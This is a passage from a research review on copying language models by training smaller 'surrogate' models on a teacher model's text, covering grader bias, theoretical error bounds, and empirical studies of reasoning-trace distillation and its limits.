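Many studies of imitation use a language model to grade responses, and the grader's preferences can be mistaken for differences between the models being tested. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* (2026) cites evidence that judges favour their own writing and that of models from the same family. Hasan avoided this by using a Llama model to judge Qwen responses. But in the SODA experiments, GPT-4o graded surrogates trained on text from GPT-5-Chat, so a surrogate could score higher by sounding like an OpenAI model.

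Length and formatting also sway judges, and swapping the order of the responses doesn't correct for this. In Hasan's tests, the length ratio between surrogate and teacher responses averaged 1.07 to 1.14, so a judge could have gained some of its advantage from length alone. Length is a legitimate clue for identifying the teacher, but relying on it in a capability test would be an error.

A judge's accuracy may also depend on which model wrote the answers it grades. *SLMJury* (2026), which tests small models as judges, uses answers from both a strong model and a weaker one for this reason. A judge that sees only a strong model's answers mostly confirms correct work and rarely has to catch a subtle mistake. If a surrogate improves during training, a change in its score could partly come from a change in the judge's accuracy.

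In *Uncovering the Turing Test's Latent Signal* (2026), a teacher model judges whether answers are its own. The study measures the gap between how often the teacher recognises its own answers and how often it mistakes a student's answers for its own. Subtracting the two rates guards against a judge that accepts everything, whose gap would be zero. The study uses questions with checkable answers so that it can measure capability separately.

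A fidelity test has to grade the surrogate against the teacher's answer, including its mistakes. *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities* graded against the original article instead, which is the right choice for measuring capability because grading against the teacher's answer would have rewarded mimicry. Its judges came from Google, NVIDIA and Mistral, and none belonged to the teacher's or the surrogate's model family. They didn't know which model had written an answer, and a finding counted only if it held for each judge separately.

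## How many responses imitation needs, and to which prompts

Behaviour cloning trains a system to predict what an expert would do next in each situation, as when a robot learns to grasp a cup from recordings of a person doing it. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, point out that training a language model on example text is behaviour cloning. The prompt is the starting situation, each token is an action, and the text with that token added is the next situation. Results about behaviour cloning therefore apply to surrogates, including a bound on how fast the surrogate's error shrinks as the number of responses grows.

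### A bound on the error

The bound concerns a developer who picks the surrogate from a finite set of candidate models, $\Pi$. For a neural network, the candidates are all the possible settings of its weights. The developer draws $n$ prompts at random, stores one teacher response to each, and picks the candidate with the lowest total cross-entropy loss. Foster and colleagues assume that one of the candidates behaves exactly like the teacher. Then, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

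$$D_H^2(P_S, P_T) \le \frac{2\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Here $|\Pi|$ is the number of candidates, $\delta$ is the accepted risk of an unlucky sample, and $P_S$ and $P_T$ are the surrogate's and the teacher's distributions over whole responses to prompts of the kind used in training. The left side is the squared Hellinger distance, which adds up a squared difference over every possible outcome $z$:

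$$D_H^2(P, Q) = \sum_z \left(\sqrt{P(z)} - \sqrt{Q(z)}\right)^2$$

The squared Hellinger distance is 0 when the distributions are equal and 2 when they have no outcome in common. For the three-token example used earlier, where the teacher's probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and the surrogate's are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, it is 0.044.

The bound covers whole responses even though training works token by token, because the token losses add up to the loss on the whole response.

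Suppose $\log(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 1,000 and the developer has 100,000 responses. The squared distance is then at most 0.02, and doubling the data halves the bound. Extra confidence requires little more data, since cutting $\delta$ from 1% to 0.01% adds only 4.6 to the 1,000.

A squared distance of 0.02 limits how much the two models can differ on anything an evaluator might check, such as their error rates.

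| Teacher's error rate | Highest error rate the surrogate could have |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 64% |

In the first row, the teacher never gives a wrong answer, so each wrong answer adds exactly the surrogate's probability for it to the sum, and those probabilities cannot total more than 0.02. The other rows come from applying the distance to two outcomes, right and wrong. A reliable teacher is much easier to match than an erratic one. Halving the surrogate's excess errors takes twice as many responses with a perfect teacher and about four times as many with one that is right half the time.

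For a language model, 1,000 is far too small a value of $\log|\Pi|$. A 32-bit weight has $2^{32}$ possible values and adds about 22 to the logarithm, so 1,000 corresponds to a model with 45 weights. For a model with 8 billion weights, the logarithm is about $1.8 \times 10^{11}$, and reducing the bound to 0.02 would take 18 trillion responses. Real surrogates learn from thousands, partly because they start from a model that already handles language, and partly because nearby settings of the weights give nearly the same behaviour, so counting each setting as a separate candidate exaggerates the difficulty. The theorem shows how error shrinks with more data, but a developer can't use it to decide how many responses to collect.

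### When the surrogate cannot represent the teacher

A model with 8 billion parameters probably can't behave exactly like one with 70 billion. If the teacher uses hidden reasoning or looks things up, there may be no model that can match it from the prompt alone. In either case, the assumption that one of the candidate models equals the teacher would fail, and some error would remain however much text the developer collected.

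How much remains depends on the response length and on how one measures the mismatch. Foster and colleagues give a bound for an older form of behaviour cloning that counts wrong tokens instead of using the log loss. If even the best candidate disagrees with the teacher on a fraction $\varepsilon$ of tokens, the score can fall by on the order of $RH\varepsilon$, where $H$ is the response length and $R$ is the highest possible score. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $H = 500$ and $R = 1$, that is half the highest possible score.

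Their bound for the log loss has no $H$ in it, but it measures the mismatch with a stricter quantity, the chi-squared divergence between the distributions over whole responses, which tends to grow with response length. If the tokens were independent and the divergence were only 0.001 at each one, it would be 0.65 over 500 tokens. So whether or not $H$ appears in the bound, a mismatch that is negligible at each token can matter a lot over a long response.

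When neither candidate matches the teacher, the worse one can even have the lower log loss. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves this with an example that has one prompt, to which the teacher always gives the same correct answer. One candidate picks at random from a list of 100 answers and the other from a list of 101. The lists share only the teacher's answer. Every answer on the longer list is correct, but on the shorter list only the teacher's answer is. The first candidate gives the teacher's answer a probability of 1/100 and the second gives it 1/101, so the first has the lower log loss, although it is wrong 99% of the time. More responses don't help, because they are all the same answer.

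The example is artificial, since a real developer would have a candidate that repeats the teacher's answer. But it shows why a model that can't reproduce the teacher can still give bad answers despite a low loss on the teacher's text.

### Prompts in training and prompts in use

The bound is an average over the training prompts. If 1% of those prompts are legal questions, a surrogate could share no answers with the teacher on any of them and still have an average squared distance of 0.02, which is 1% of the maximum of 2. If half of a law firm's prompts are legal questions, the same surrogate's average squared distance on the firm's prompts could be 1.0.

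The theorem gives no guarantee for kinds of prompt that never appeared in training. A surrogate may still do well on them, because it learned a pattern that also applies to them or because its starting model could already answer them. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, described earlier, surrogates improved much more on unseen prompts from the training collection than on prompts from other sources.

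### How errors build up

When a surrogate generates a response, it continues its own text, but it was trained only on the teacher's. Suppose it has a 1 in 1,000 chance of departing from the teacher at each token. Over a 500-token response, the chance of at least one departure is 39%. If the surrogate recovers immediately each time, responses average 0.5 bad tokens. If the first departure leads it into text unlike its training data and it never recovers, the average is about 107.

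Ross and Bagnell showed in 2010 that, in the worst case, total error can grow with the square of the response length. Their result led many researchers to regard behaviour cloning as unsuited to long tasks.

Foster and colleagues reach a more optimistic conclusion by counting errors per response instead of per token. Take a teacher that always writes the same response to a given prompt, as one does at temperature zero. The surrogate's text and the teacher's are identical until the first token where they differ. The chance of a difference somewhere in the response is therefore the same whether one follows the teacher's text or the surrogate's, so a surrogate that rarely departs from the stored responses also rarely departs when it writes alone. They show that the average loss in score is at most $4R$ times the squared Hellinger distance. Combined with a version of the bound above, this gives

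$$\text{loss in score} \le \frac{8R\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

Response length does not appear explicitly, but it could enter through $|\Pi|$. It would if the model had separate weights for each position, because a longer response would then need more weights. Language models use the same weights at every position, so a longer response gives those weights more examples to learn from.

On this account, errors build up in practice because the surrogate has not learned the distribution over whole responses well enough, not because training on one token at a time is fundamentally flawed. But that distribution is still harder to learn for longer responses. A surrogate that slips once per 1,000 tokens has a squared Hellinger distance from this kind of teacher of 0.05 over 50 tokens and 0.44 over 500. To keep the distance constant as responses get longer, the slip rate has to fall.

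The experiments give mixed support. In each one, the copy started from random weights and had the same architecture as the original, so it could in principle match the original exactly. For a simulated walking figure and the Atari game Beamrider, lengthening episodes from 50 to 500 steps did not make the copies worse, and in Beamrider they improved slightly. The only language task was closing a sequence of nested brackets in the right order, with a small GPT-2 model as the original. The copies got worse at this task as the required sequence grew longer.

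Foster and colleagues attribute this to the task getting harder. As evidence, they report that the size of the teacher's weights, a rough measure of its complexity, also grew with length. That fits the theory but doesn't rule out other causes. Longer answers to real questions can also be harder to produce, as longer bracket sequences are.

### Teachers that choose at random

When a chat model samples its text, its surrogate has to learn how often each response occurs. Unless the teacher's score barely varies, the gap between its score and the surrogate's then shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ training responses, instead of $1/n$ as with a deterministic teacher.

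The effect of response length depends on the scoring. If a response gets a single grade, such as right or wrong, the bound has no explicit penalty for length. If each token can earn up to one point, the maximum score grows with length, and so does the number of responses needed to keep the total loss below a fixed number of points. That number grows with the square of the length for a teacher whose responses are random, so doubling the length takes four times as many responses. It grows only in proportion to the length for a teacher whose responses are fixed.

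Foster and colleagues prove that no training method can avoid the square in general. Under the same bound, however, a developer who cares about the average score per token rather than the total needs no more responses for long answers than for short ones. Most evaluations of chat models grade the whole answer, so the penalty for length matters less for them than it first appears.

### Whether interactive access would help

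A developer could let the surrogate write and query the teacher at each position for what it would have written next. The training data would then include the surrogate's own mistakes and the teacher's recoveries from them. DAgger (Ross et al., 2011) works this way. Earlier theoretical work found that, on long tasks, it needs far fewer demonstrations than ordinary behaviour cloning if single mistakes are easy to recover from.

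Much of that advantage disappears in Foster and colleagues' analysis. When the candidate models include the teacher and use the same weights at every position, training on stored responses with the log loss has a guarantee about as good as DAgger's. They also construct a problem with two situations, two actions and two candidate models on which no method can beat the stored-response bound by more than a constant factor, even with interactive access.

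Interactive access to the teacher can still help a lot on particular problems. In one example, the task has two steps. The teacher's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but a wrong first action does no harm as long as the second corrects it. A developer with only recordings of the teacher has to learn the complicated pattern, and the number of recordings needed grows with its complexity. A developer with interactive access can let the surrogate make a poor first move, see how the teacher recovers, and learn only the easy second step, which takes a handful of episodes.

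This example may describe a small surrogate's situation better than the general theorem does. An 8-billion-parameter surrogate that can't reproduce the teacher's openings might still learn how the teacher would finish openings the surrogate writes. The example is contrived, as the paper says, and it doesn't show how often real text has this structure.

In another example, the learner gains by deliberately entering a situation the teacher never enters, because the teacher's behaviour there would immediately show which of two models it is. The equivalent for a chat model would be an unusually informative prompt, but such prompts are hard to find in practice. In Hasan's experiments, covered in the previous section, choosing the prompts on which teacher and surrogate disagreed most did not reliably work better than choosing prompts at random.

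### Arbitrary choices are impossible to copy

Some of what a teacher writes follows no rule that a surrogate could learn. Joshi and colleagues use this fact to distinguish copying a teacher from answering as well as the teacher does.

Suppose there are $2m$ equally likely prompts, each with two acceptable answers, 0 and 1. For each prompt, a coin flip fixed which answer the teacher always gives. The developer collects $m$ responses, so at least half of the prompts are missing from the training data. The data contain no information about the coin flip for a missing prompt, so any guess has an average error of 1/2 in total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two models give to any event. The average error over all prompts is therefore at least 1/4. This holds for every training method and every sample size, because we can construct the example with $2m$ prompts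 for any $m$.

A model needs no data to answer acceptably, because both answers to every prompt are fine. With 1,000 responses and 2,000 prompts, a model that always outputs 0 gets a perfect score for acceptability but matches the teacher on only about half of the prompts.

The example is consistent with the bound of Foster and colleagues. Each prompt has two possible answers, so there are $2^{2m}$ possible teachers. The logarithm of that number is about $1.39m$, so with $m$ responses the bound is about 2.8. The distance can't exceed 2, so the bound holds but gives no information in this case.

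How much this matters for imitating a chat model depends on how many of the model's choices are arbitrary in this sense. A teacher that chooses between two answers at random, with equal probability, is easy to copy, because a surrogate that gives each answer half the time has exactly the same distribution. Copying is hard when the teacher strongly favors one answer on each prompt and no pattern connects the favored answers across prompts. Collecting text at temperature zero can create such cases, because tiny details of the prompt may decide which of two nearly tied words the teacher always picks.

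Many of a teacher's preferences are consistent across prompts. A teacher may use bullet points across thousands of prompts, for example, and a surrogate can learn the habit from the teacher's responses to a few hundred of them. So a surrogate will probably learn the teacher's style and general competence long before it can predict which of several equally good examples the teacher will use.

### Copying a narrow task: question answering

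The amount of data needed also depends on how much of the model's behaviour the developer wants to copy. A narrow task has fewer plausible responses, and in many studies surprisingly little text was enough to copy a model's behaviour on one such task.

In *Model Leeching*, an early example from 2023, Birch, Hackett and colleagues copied how ChatGPT-3.5-Turbo answers questions about a passage of text. The questions came from SQuAD, a public dataset in which every answer is a phrase in the passage. They sent about 100,000 questions and got 83,335 usable replies. The other 17% of requests failed or returned faulty replies. Collection took 48 hours and cost $50. They estimated that human annotators would have charged $3,600 to label the same questions.

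They trained versions of BERT, ALBERT and RoBERTa, much smaller models from 2018 and 2019, on 76,130 of these examples and tested them on the other 7,205. The best surrogate, RoBERTa Large, gave exactly the same answer as ChatGPT on 73% of the questions. Measured against SQuAD's own answers, it was right on 75% and ChatGPT on 74%.

The 73% overstates how much the surrogate learned from ChatGPT. Birch and colleagues also trained each model on SQuAD's human-written answers instead of ChatGPT's replies, and the surrogates' exact agreement with ChatGPT was at most 10.49% higher than that of these baselines. Most of the agreement therefore comes from both models finding the right phrase rather than from imitation. Birch and colleagues used only one data size, so we can't tell from this study whether 10,000 replies would have worked as well as 76,130.

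### Copying coding skills

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023) used longer outputs in *On Extracting Specialized Code Abilities from Large Language Models*. They copied three coding skills from OpenAI's text-davinci-003: writing Python from a description, translating Java into C#, and summarising code in a sentence. Their surrogates were CodeT5 (220 million parameters) and CodeBERT (125 million). They took the training prompts from one public dataset and the test problems from another.

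They also trained the same models on the public dataset's own answers, and on data from the same source as the test data. The table shows the results for CodeT5. The scores are BLEU for summaries and CodeBLEU for code. Both run from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with reference answers, and CodeBLEU also compares the structure of programs.

| Task | Queries | Before training | Public dataset's answers | Teacher's answers | Answers from the test's source |
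|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 2,000 | 1.40 | 11.53 | 24.84 | 24.21 |
| Translating code | 10,000 | 4.38 | 27.21 | 72.19 | 84.30 |
| Summarising code | 8,000 | 3.84 | 17.25 | 17.72 | 18.95 |

The teacher's answers were much better training data than the public answers for writing and translating code, but barely better for summaries. The comparison with the untrained model, which the question-answering study lacked, shows that the skill did not come from pretraining alone.

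The surrogate outscored its teacher on translation and summaries, but the summary result is weak evidence of greater ability. The teacher scored 12.90 on summaries because it wrote long descriptions where the reference was a few words, such as "Patch a resource." A surrogate can score higher by writing shorter summaries, without understanding code any better. The study didn't measure how often the surrogate matched the teacher, so its results are evidence of capability, not fidelity.

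The wording of the prompts mattered as much as any other factor. For translation, the CodeT5 surrogate scored 36.31 when the prompts gave only the instruction and the code, 72.19 when they also included a few worked examples, and 34.64 when they instead asked the teacher to reason step by step first. The worked examples probably showed the teacher what form its answers should take, so they more closely resembled the reference answers. Asking for reasoning gave the best result only for writing code, and by a small margin (24.84 against 23.67).

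Longer responses didn't necessarily contain more to learn from. Two of the researchers read 150 step-by-step responses for each task and found a meaningful explanation in only 7 of the summaries and 13 of the code-writing answers. In most of the others, the explanation just repeated the answer. The number of responses therefore only partly measures how much information the developer has.

Li and colleagues report that scores changed by between 42% and 115% with the number of queries and worked examples, but only slightly with the teacher's temperature. They also found that surrogates trained on text from gpt-3.5-turbo did about 93% as well as those trained on text from text-davinci-003. These surrogates are small by today's standards. A current 8-billion-parameter model would start with much more coding ability, so it would probably gain less from the same number of queries.

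### How performance grows with data on a narrow task

*Scaling Laws for Task-Specific LLM Distillation* (Ghita, Desai and Boier, 2026), a study from NVIDIA, is the best evidence here for a larger range of data sizes. The task was to sort financial news headlines into 35 types of event, such as a dividend increase or a product recall. Another model wrote the headlines, and the teacher, Qwen3-32B, labelled them. The training set had up to 400,000 examples.

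The surrogates are pruned copies of the teacher, made by deleting some of its layers, attention heads and neurons, which requires access to its weights and not only its text. Two of the four training methods also match the teacher's logits. The other two train only low-rank adapters (LoRA), using cross-entropy on the teacher's text. One of these trains on the label alone, and the other on the teacher's reasoning followed by the label.

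With the surrogate fixed at half the teacher's size, both LoRA methods improved quickly and then levelled off. The best method for classification, which matched the logits over both reasoning and label, kept improving throughout. One would expect the levelling off if the surrogate, or the part of it that training can change, can't represent the teacher, because extra data would then reduce only the sampling error. The limit could also come from the text itself. The experiment can't distinguish the two explanations because the logit-based method also updated many more weights.

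When the LoRA surrogate trained on reasoning, the probabilities it gave to the correct class improved at first and then got worse as the dataset grew, although its classification accuracy held up. The researchers suggest that long reasoning texts compete with the label for the adapters' limited capacity. They had already given the reasoning and the label half of the loss each, to keep the reasoning from outweighing a label of a few tokens. Training was unstable without this split.

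To separate the effect of the surrogate's size from the effect of training, the full 32-billion-parameter teacher was given the same training in a control experiment, using 200,000 of its own labelled examples. The score is macro F1, which averages a measure of accuracy over the 35 classes and equals 1 for perfect agreement with the teacher.

| Model after LoRA training on 200,000 examples | Macro F1 |
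|---|---|
| Full teacher | 0.706 |
| Pruned to 37% of its size | 0.696 |
| Pruned to 16% of its size | 0.525 |

The full-size teacher matched itself perfectly before training but scored 0.706 afterward. Cutting it to about a third of its size barely lowered the score further, while cutting it to a sixth lowered it a lot. Ghita and colleagues conclude that training caused more of the disagreement than compression did.

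Part of that disagreement may have come from the labels, because the teacher produced the training labels with its reasoning mode on and the test labels with it off.

The study also measured how training on narrow prompts affects general knowledge. The teacher scored 83.6 on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and the copy pruned to half its size scored 40.3 before distillation. LoRA training on labels alone left the score close to 40.3. LoRA training on reasoning raised it, and with the most data it recovered more general knowledge than any other method, even though every prompt was a financial headline. The reasoning texts presumably contained enough ordinary language and inference to restore abilities that pruning had damaged.

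That experiment restored knowledge to a damaged copy of the teacher, which may be easier than teaching the same knowledge to an unrelated model. It also depended on seeing the reasoning, which many commercial services hide. The evidence is less encouraging for broad behaviour without that advantage. In Liu and colleagues' comparison, neither accuracy nor fidelity rose consistently between 100 and 10,000 queries.

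## Which abilities and habits pass to the surrogate

Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, several groups fine-tuned small open models on its responses, and some reported that the resulting models were nearly as good. Vicuna's developers estimated that their model reached 90% of ChatGPT's quality. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) concluded in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* that such surrogates learned ChatGPT's style but little of its knowledge or problem-solving ability. Later work on reasoning traces has overturned part of that conclusion.

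### The 2023 study

Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT's output, taken from public sources, mainly conversations that users had posted online. About 70 crowd workers then compared the surrogates' answers to 255 new prompts with ChatGPT's, without knowing which model had written which. They rated about 70% of the best surrogate's answers as equal to ChatGPT's or better.

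On benchmarks, however, surrogates trained on the broad mix of conversations did no better than their base models on MMLU, Natural Questions (short questions with answers in Wikipedia) or HumanEval (programming), and sometimes did worse. More imitation data didn't help, but a larger base model did.

Gudibande and colleagues attribute the raters' enthusiasm to style, which they measured by comparing each surrogate's responses with ChatGPT's.

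| Measure | LLaMA before imitation | After 20 million tokens | After 150 million tokens | A second ChatGPT response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes a list when ChatGPT does | 13% | 50% | 81% | 83% |
| Writes a summary paragraph when ChatGPT does | 2% | 40% | 48% | 55% |
| Correlation with the length of ChatGPT's response | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Authoritative tone, according to GPT-4 | 57% | 99% | 98% | 98% |

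Two ChatGPT responses to the same prompt differ, so the last column is a rough ceiling. The surrogates came close to it on all four measures. In one example, a user asked how actor-critic algorithms improve on REINFORCE, an older reinforcement learning method. The best surrogate gave an overview, a list of differences and a summary, as ChatGPT did, but its content was wrong throughout.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

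1. ChatGPT's lead in knowledge, coding and problem solving comes mainly from pretraining, when the model learns from a large part of the web.
2. Imitation data is about a thousand times smaller than pretraining data, and fine-tuning on so little text mainly teaches a model to use what it already knows.
3. Matching ChatGPT broadly would therefore take either a far larger and more varied set of responses or a better base model.
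4. So a developer with a weak base model cannot close the gap through cheap imitation.

One experiment complicates the second premise. Gudibande and colleagues had ChatGPT write about 6,000 short questions and answers in the style of Natural Questions, then trained surrogates on those alone. The table shows the percentage of benchmark questions each model answered correctly. ChatGPT answered 31% correctly.

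| Training data | LLaMA 7B | LLaMA 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 | 20 |
| Broad mix of conversations | 10 | 15 |
| Short factual questions | 22 | 27 |

Training on the 6,000 short generated questions closed about a third of the gap to ChatGPT for the smaller model and almost two thirds for the larger one. Those questions can't have contained many of the benchmark's answers. The benchmark gives credit only for an exact match, so the gains probably came from learning to reply in a few words. Exact matching may also explain part of the drop after training on conversations, since a correct answer inside a chatty paragraph scores zero.

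### Training on reasoning traces

ChatGPT's replies in 2023 mostly showed the finished answer. In 2025, DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that showed users long reasoning traces, along with small models trained on about 800,000 of R1's responses. Several groups then built public datasets of traces from R1 and similar models.

*OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) collected 1.2 million responses from QwQ-32B, an open reasoning model, and fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them with the ordinary cross-entropy loss.

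| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 8.0% | 53.3% |
| LiveCodeBench, June 2024 to January 2025 (programming) | 16.3% | 51.7% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 24.6% | 53.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple-choice questions (specialist knowledge) | 12.7% | 10.2% |

GPQA has four options per question, so the model went from chance-level accuracy to getting more than half right. Earlier versions of the project, trained on 17,000, 114,000 and about 1 million traces, scored 12.7%, 25.3% and 38.7% on AIME 2025. The recipe changed along with the size, so the growth in data doesn't account for all the improvement.

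Other projects have used far fewer or far more traces. *The Challenge of Teaching Reasoning to LLMs Without RL or Distillation* (2025) describes a set of 3.2 million solutions to 540,000 mathematics problems, used to train the winner of a mathematics competition for AI systems. It also describes s1-32B, which was trained on 1,000 questions with traces and beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27% on competition problems. The method has since spread to agents, which work through a task by issuing commands. *Open-SWE-Traces* (2026) collected more than 200,000 recordings of agents working on software in nine programming languages. Models trained on them fixed 61.7% of the software issues in SWE-bench Verified and 36.8% in the harder SWE-bench Pro.

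These results contradict the 2023 finding that imitation leaves coding and problem solving unchanged, but not the whole argument, because its third premise allowed for a much larger dataset or a better base model. The OpenThoughts surrogate had both. Its 1.2 million training responses would total 6 billion tokens if they averaged 5,000 each, 40 times the most that Gudibande and colleagues used. Its base model already solved 70.8% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition-style questions.

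Data quantity can't be the whole explanation, since 1,000 traces were enough for large gains in a 32-billion-parameter model. A trace contains the working and the result, so each intermediate step becomes a hard label. The surrogate also learns to write thousands of tokens of working before answering, which the 2023 surrogates did not. The 2023 conclusion therefore looks correct for short answers and weak base models, but not for imitation in general. It also still describes factual recall fairly well, judging by the drop in scores on Humanity's Last Exam.

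### Drawing out an ability or teaching a new one

A rise in a benchmark score can mean that the surrogate has learned something new, or that it now uses existing knowledge more reliably. Kim, Shrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation*, separated the two by giving models many attempts at each question. If a model solves a question with probability $p$ on one attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in $k$ attempts is

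$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

Pass@k is the chance that a model solves a question at least once in k attempts, averaged over a test. A model that solves a question 1% of the time has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. If training raises the single-attempt score but not pass@256, it has made the model more reliable at questions it could already sometimes solve.

One study compared three versions of a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model: the base, DeepSeek's version trained on R1's responses, and a version meant to learn reasoning patterns without new knowledge. The third was trained only on problems that the base had solved at least once in 256 attempts, with up to four correct responses from QwQ-32B to each. This raised single-attempt accuracy on MATH500 from 60% to 68%, but the base overtook it as the number of attempts grew. DeepSeek's version stayed ahead of the base.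 Given 256 attempts per problem, it solved 70.0% of AIME 2025 at least once, against the base's 56.7%, and doubling the base's attempts to 512 didn't raise its score.

Their own version also did worse on some hard problems. Of 18 test questions that the base model solved between one and four times in 256 attempts, their version never solved 7, while DeepSeek's version never solved 2. Some of this is luck, since an unchanged model that solves a question once in 256 attempts on average has a 37% chance of failing all of the next 256, but luck alone is a less convincing explanation for 7 out of 18.

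Kim and colleagues conclude that imitation helps a model solve problems it couldn't solve before only when it brings new knowledge. But their comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of knowledge, because DeepSeek's version had a different teacher and at least 25 times as many responses. Its lead over the base on AIME 2025 is also only four questions out of 30. The filter on the training problems did little, because the base had solved about 97% of them at least once. The experiment shows only that a modest number of traces on manageable problems made the model more reliable without helping it solve new ones.

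Yu, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words*, provide stronger evidence that much of the gain from traces comes from drawing out ability the surrogate already has. They had Qwen3-4B answer 3,000 mathematics problems 16 times each, then trained separate models on the 22,222 responses that reached the right answer and the 25,778 that did not. Across several base models and two loss functions, training only on wrong responses produced 94.7% of the gain from training on right ones. A surrogate is unlikely to have learned new mathematical facts from failed solutions, although a solution with a wrong answer may still contain many correct steps.

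They also checked whether the models had memorised the mistakes. Before training, Qwen3-4B-Base solved about 13% of the training problems. It solved 34.6% after training on wrong responses to those problems, almost as many as the 36.4% it solved after training on right ones. Consistent with this, Guha and colleagues found that filtering out wrong answers gave no significant improvement.

In another test, Yu and colleagues trained an 8B and a 14B base model only on problems that each already solved in at least seven of eight attempts, which left 444 problems for the smaller model and 643 for the larger. They sampled the teacher repeatedly on these problems to bring the data up to the usual size. The gains were close to those from 3,000 random problems, even though the surrogates had almost no new answers to learn. Because the scores measure single attempts, the result is consistent with Kim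 and colleagues' finding that traces can make a model more reliable on familiar material, but it does not show whether traces also help a model solve problems it previously could not.

The base model may have a good deal of ability that ordinary sampling doesn't show. The method in *Reasoning with Sampling* (2025) resamples parts of a base model's text, favouring sequences to which the model assigns high probability. On tests of mathematics, programming and science, this raised single answers from the base model to the level of the same model after reinforcement learning, without further training. Kim and colleagues found that text alone can transfer such a gain. When they trained a base model on the correct responses of a copy that had been through reinforcement learning, its accuracy rose from 62.6% to 74.2%, compared with the copy's 74.8%. Training it on its own correct responses gave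 only 63.4%.

Artificial tasks separate knowledge from skill most cleanly. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) represented a fact as an entry in a random table that maps two digits to a third. No rule connects the entries, so a model can only memorise them. The skill was to combine several lookups in a branching calculation, where the model has to keep one result while it works out another. They trained some teachers on five extra tables and others on branching calculations, then trained copies of the same starting model to imitate each teacher.

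Surrogates learned the skill much better than the contents of the new tables. They solved 79.10% of calculations with branching patterns that neither they nor the teacher had practised, compared with 0.72% when the teacher lacked the skill. They correctly answered only 13.12% of questions about the tables. The same method raised scores on competition mathematics by 6.47 points but did not change recall of recent facts.

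This training used the teacher's probabilities and scored text that the surrogate had written, so it is not text-only imitation. It also minimised the reverse KL divergence, which weights each token by the surrogate's own probability for it. If the surrogate gives the correct digit almost no probability, training therefore barely raises that probability. Tang and Yang recovered much of the factual transfer by using the forward KL divergence, which weights tokens by the teacher's probabilities. The cross-entropy loss on a teacher's text is an estimate of the forward divergence, so text-only imitation can teach facts. However, it teaches only the facts that appear in the responses, and a broad collection of conversations contains few of the facts that any given benchmark tests.

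Distillation also favored reasoning over factual recall at a larger scale. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) added teachers' soft labels to mid-training, a stage between pretraining and fine-tuning. This improved reasoning, but no setting beat ordinary training on factual recall. After all the models went through the same fine-tuning, the gap in recall narrowed, and with larger teachers it reversed. During pretraining, a moderate amount of forward KL tended to improve both reasoning and recall.

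### When the provider hides the trace

Hiding the reasoning removes the part of the response that the studies above depend on. *Protecting Language Models Against Unauthorized Distillation through Trace Rewriting* (2026) measured the loss in accuracy by training the same surrogates on full traces and on final answers alone. The figures are percent accuracy on the school math problems in GSM8K and on the harder MATH benchmark.

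| Surrogate | GSM8K, full traces | GSM8K, answers only | MATH, full traces | MATH, answers only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 30.1 | 4.2 | 8.2 | 6.5 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 57.7 | 5.2 | 15.4 | 6.8 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 74.9 | 6.1 | 44.2 | 10.4 |

As in the earlier example of 23 × 17, a surrogate trained on bare answers has to state the result without the working. How much accuracy it loses depends on how thoroughly training replaces its own habits. In the earlier comparison of six extraction methods, training on answers alone lowered an 8B model's GSM8K score by only about 7 points. That model probably kept much of its habit of working through a problem.

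Showing other text in place of the trace doesn't necessarily help the surrogate either. In the same study, the best surrogate trained on traces that the researchers had reworded to hinder imitation scored only 13.6% on GSM8K. An accurate summary of the reasoning would presumably help more, because it would still give the main steps.

Reasoning traces also matter outside mathematics. *From Evidence to Judgment* (2025) trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B to answer questions from conflicting documents, and to refuse when the evidence called for it. Including the reasoning in the training text raised answer quality by 12 to 17 points over training on the answers alone, and the share of refusals that were justified rose by about 19 points. The runs with traces had 3% to 6% more examples, too few to explain these gaps.

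A surrogate can learn much of a reasoning model's ability from final answers alone when those answers are longer pieces of writing. In *Different Teachers, Different Capabilities*, a 0.6B surrogate trained on a reasoning model's news summaries, without the reasoning, closed 58% of the gap in summary quality between the untrained model and its teacher. Training on summaries from a non-reasoning teacher of the same size gave no gain over the untrained model. On short articles, the reasoning teacher's surrogate seemed more prone to invent details. Only 55% of its summaries were faithful to the source, compared with 74% for the other teacher's surrogates, but this difference was measured on 22 articles and was not statistically significant.

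Both results may depend on how much of the work is visible in the answer. The surrogate can learn directly from the selection and wording in a good summary, but a calculation's final number doesn't include the steps that produced it.

### Reasoning habits and errors

A surrogate trained on a teacher's traces picks up its way of working, including its bad habits. *ReJump* (2025) found that models trained on a reasoning teacher's text explored more alternatives and checked their work more often than their base models, but also overthought problems and lost track of earlier steps more often. These changes can lower scores on MATH-500, where getting each step right matters most, and raise them on the Game of 24, a number puzzle that rewards trying many combinations.

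Small surrogates sometimes learn to write text that looks like reasoning but doesn't help them solve problems. *Marco-o1 v2* (2025) describes surrogates that repeated themselves, or kept reconsidering their work and never gave an answer.

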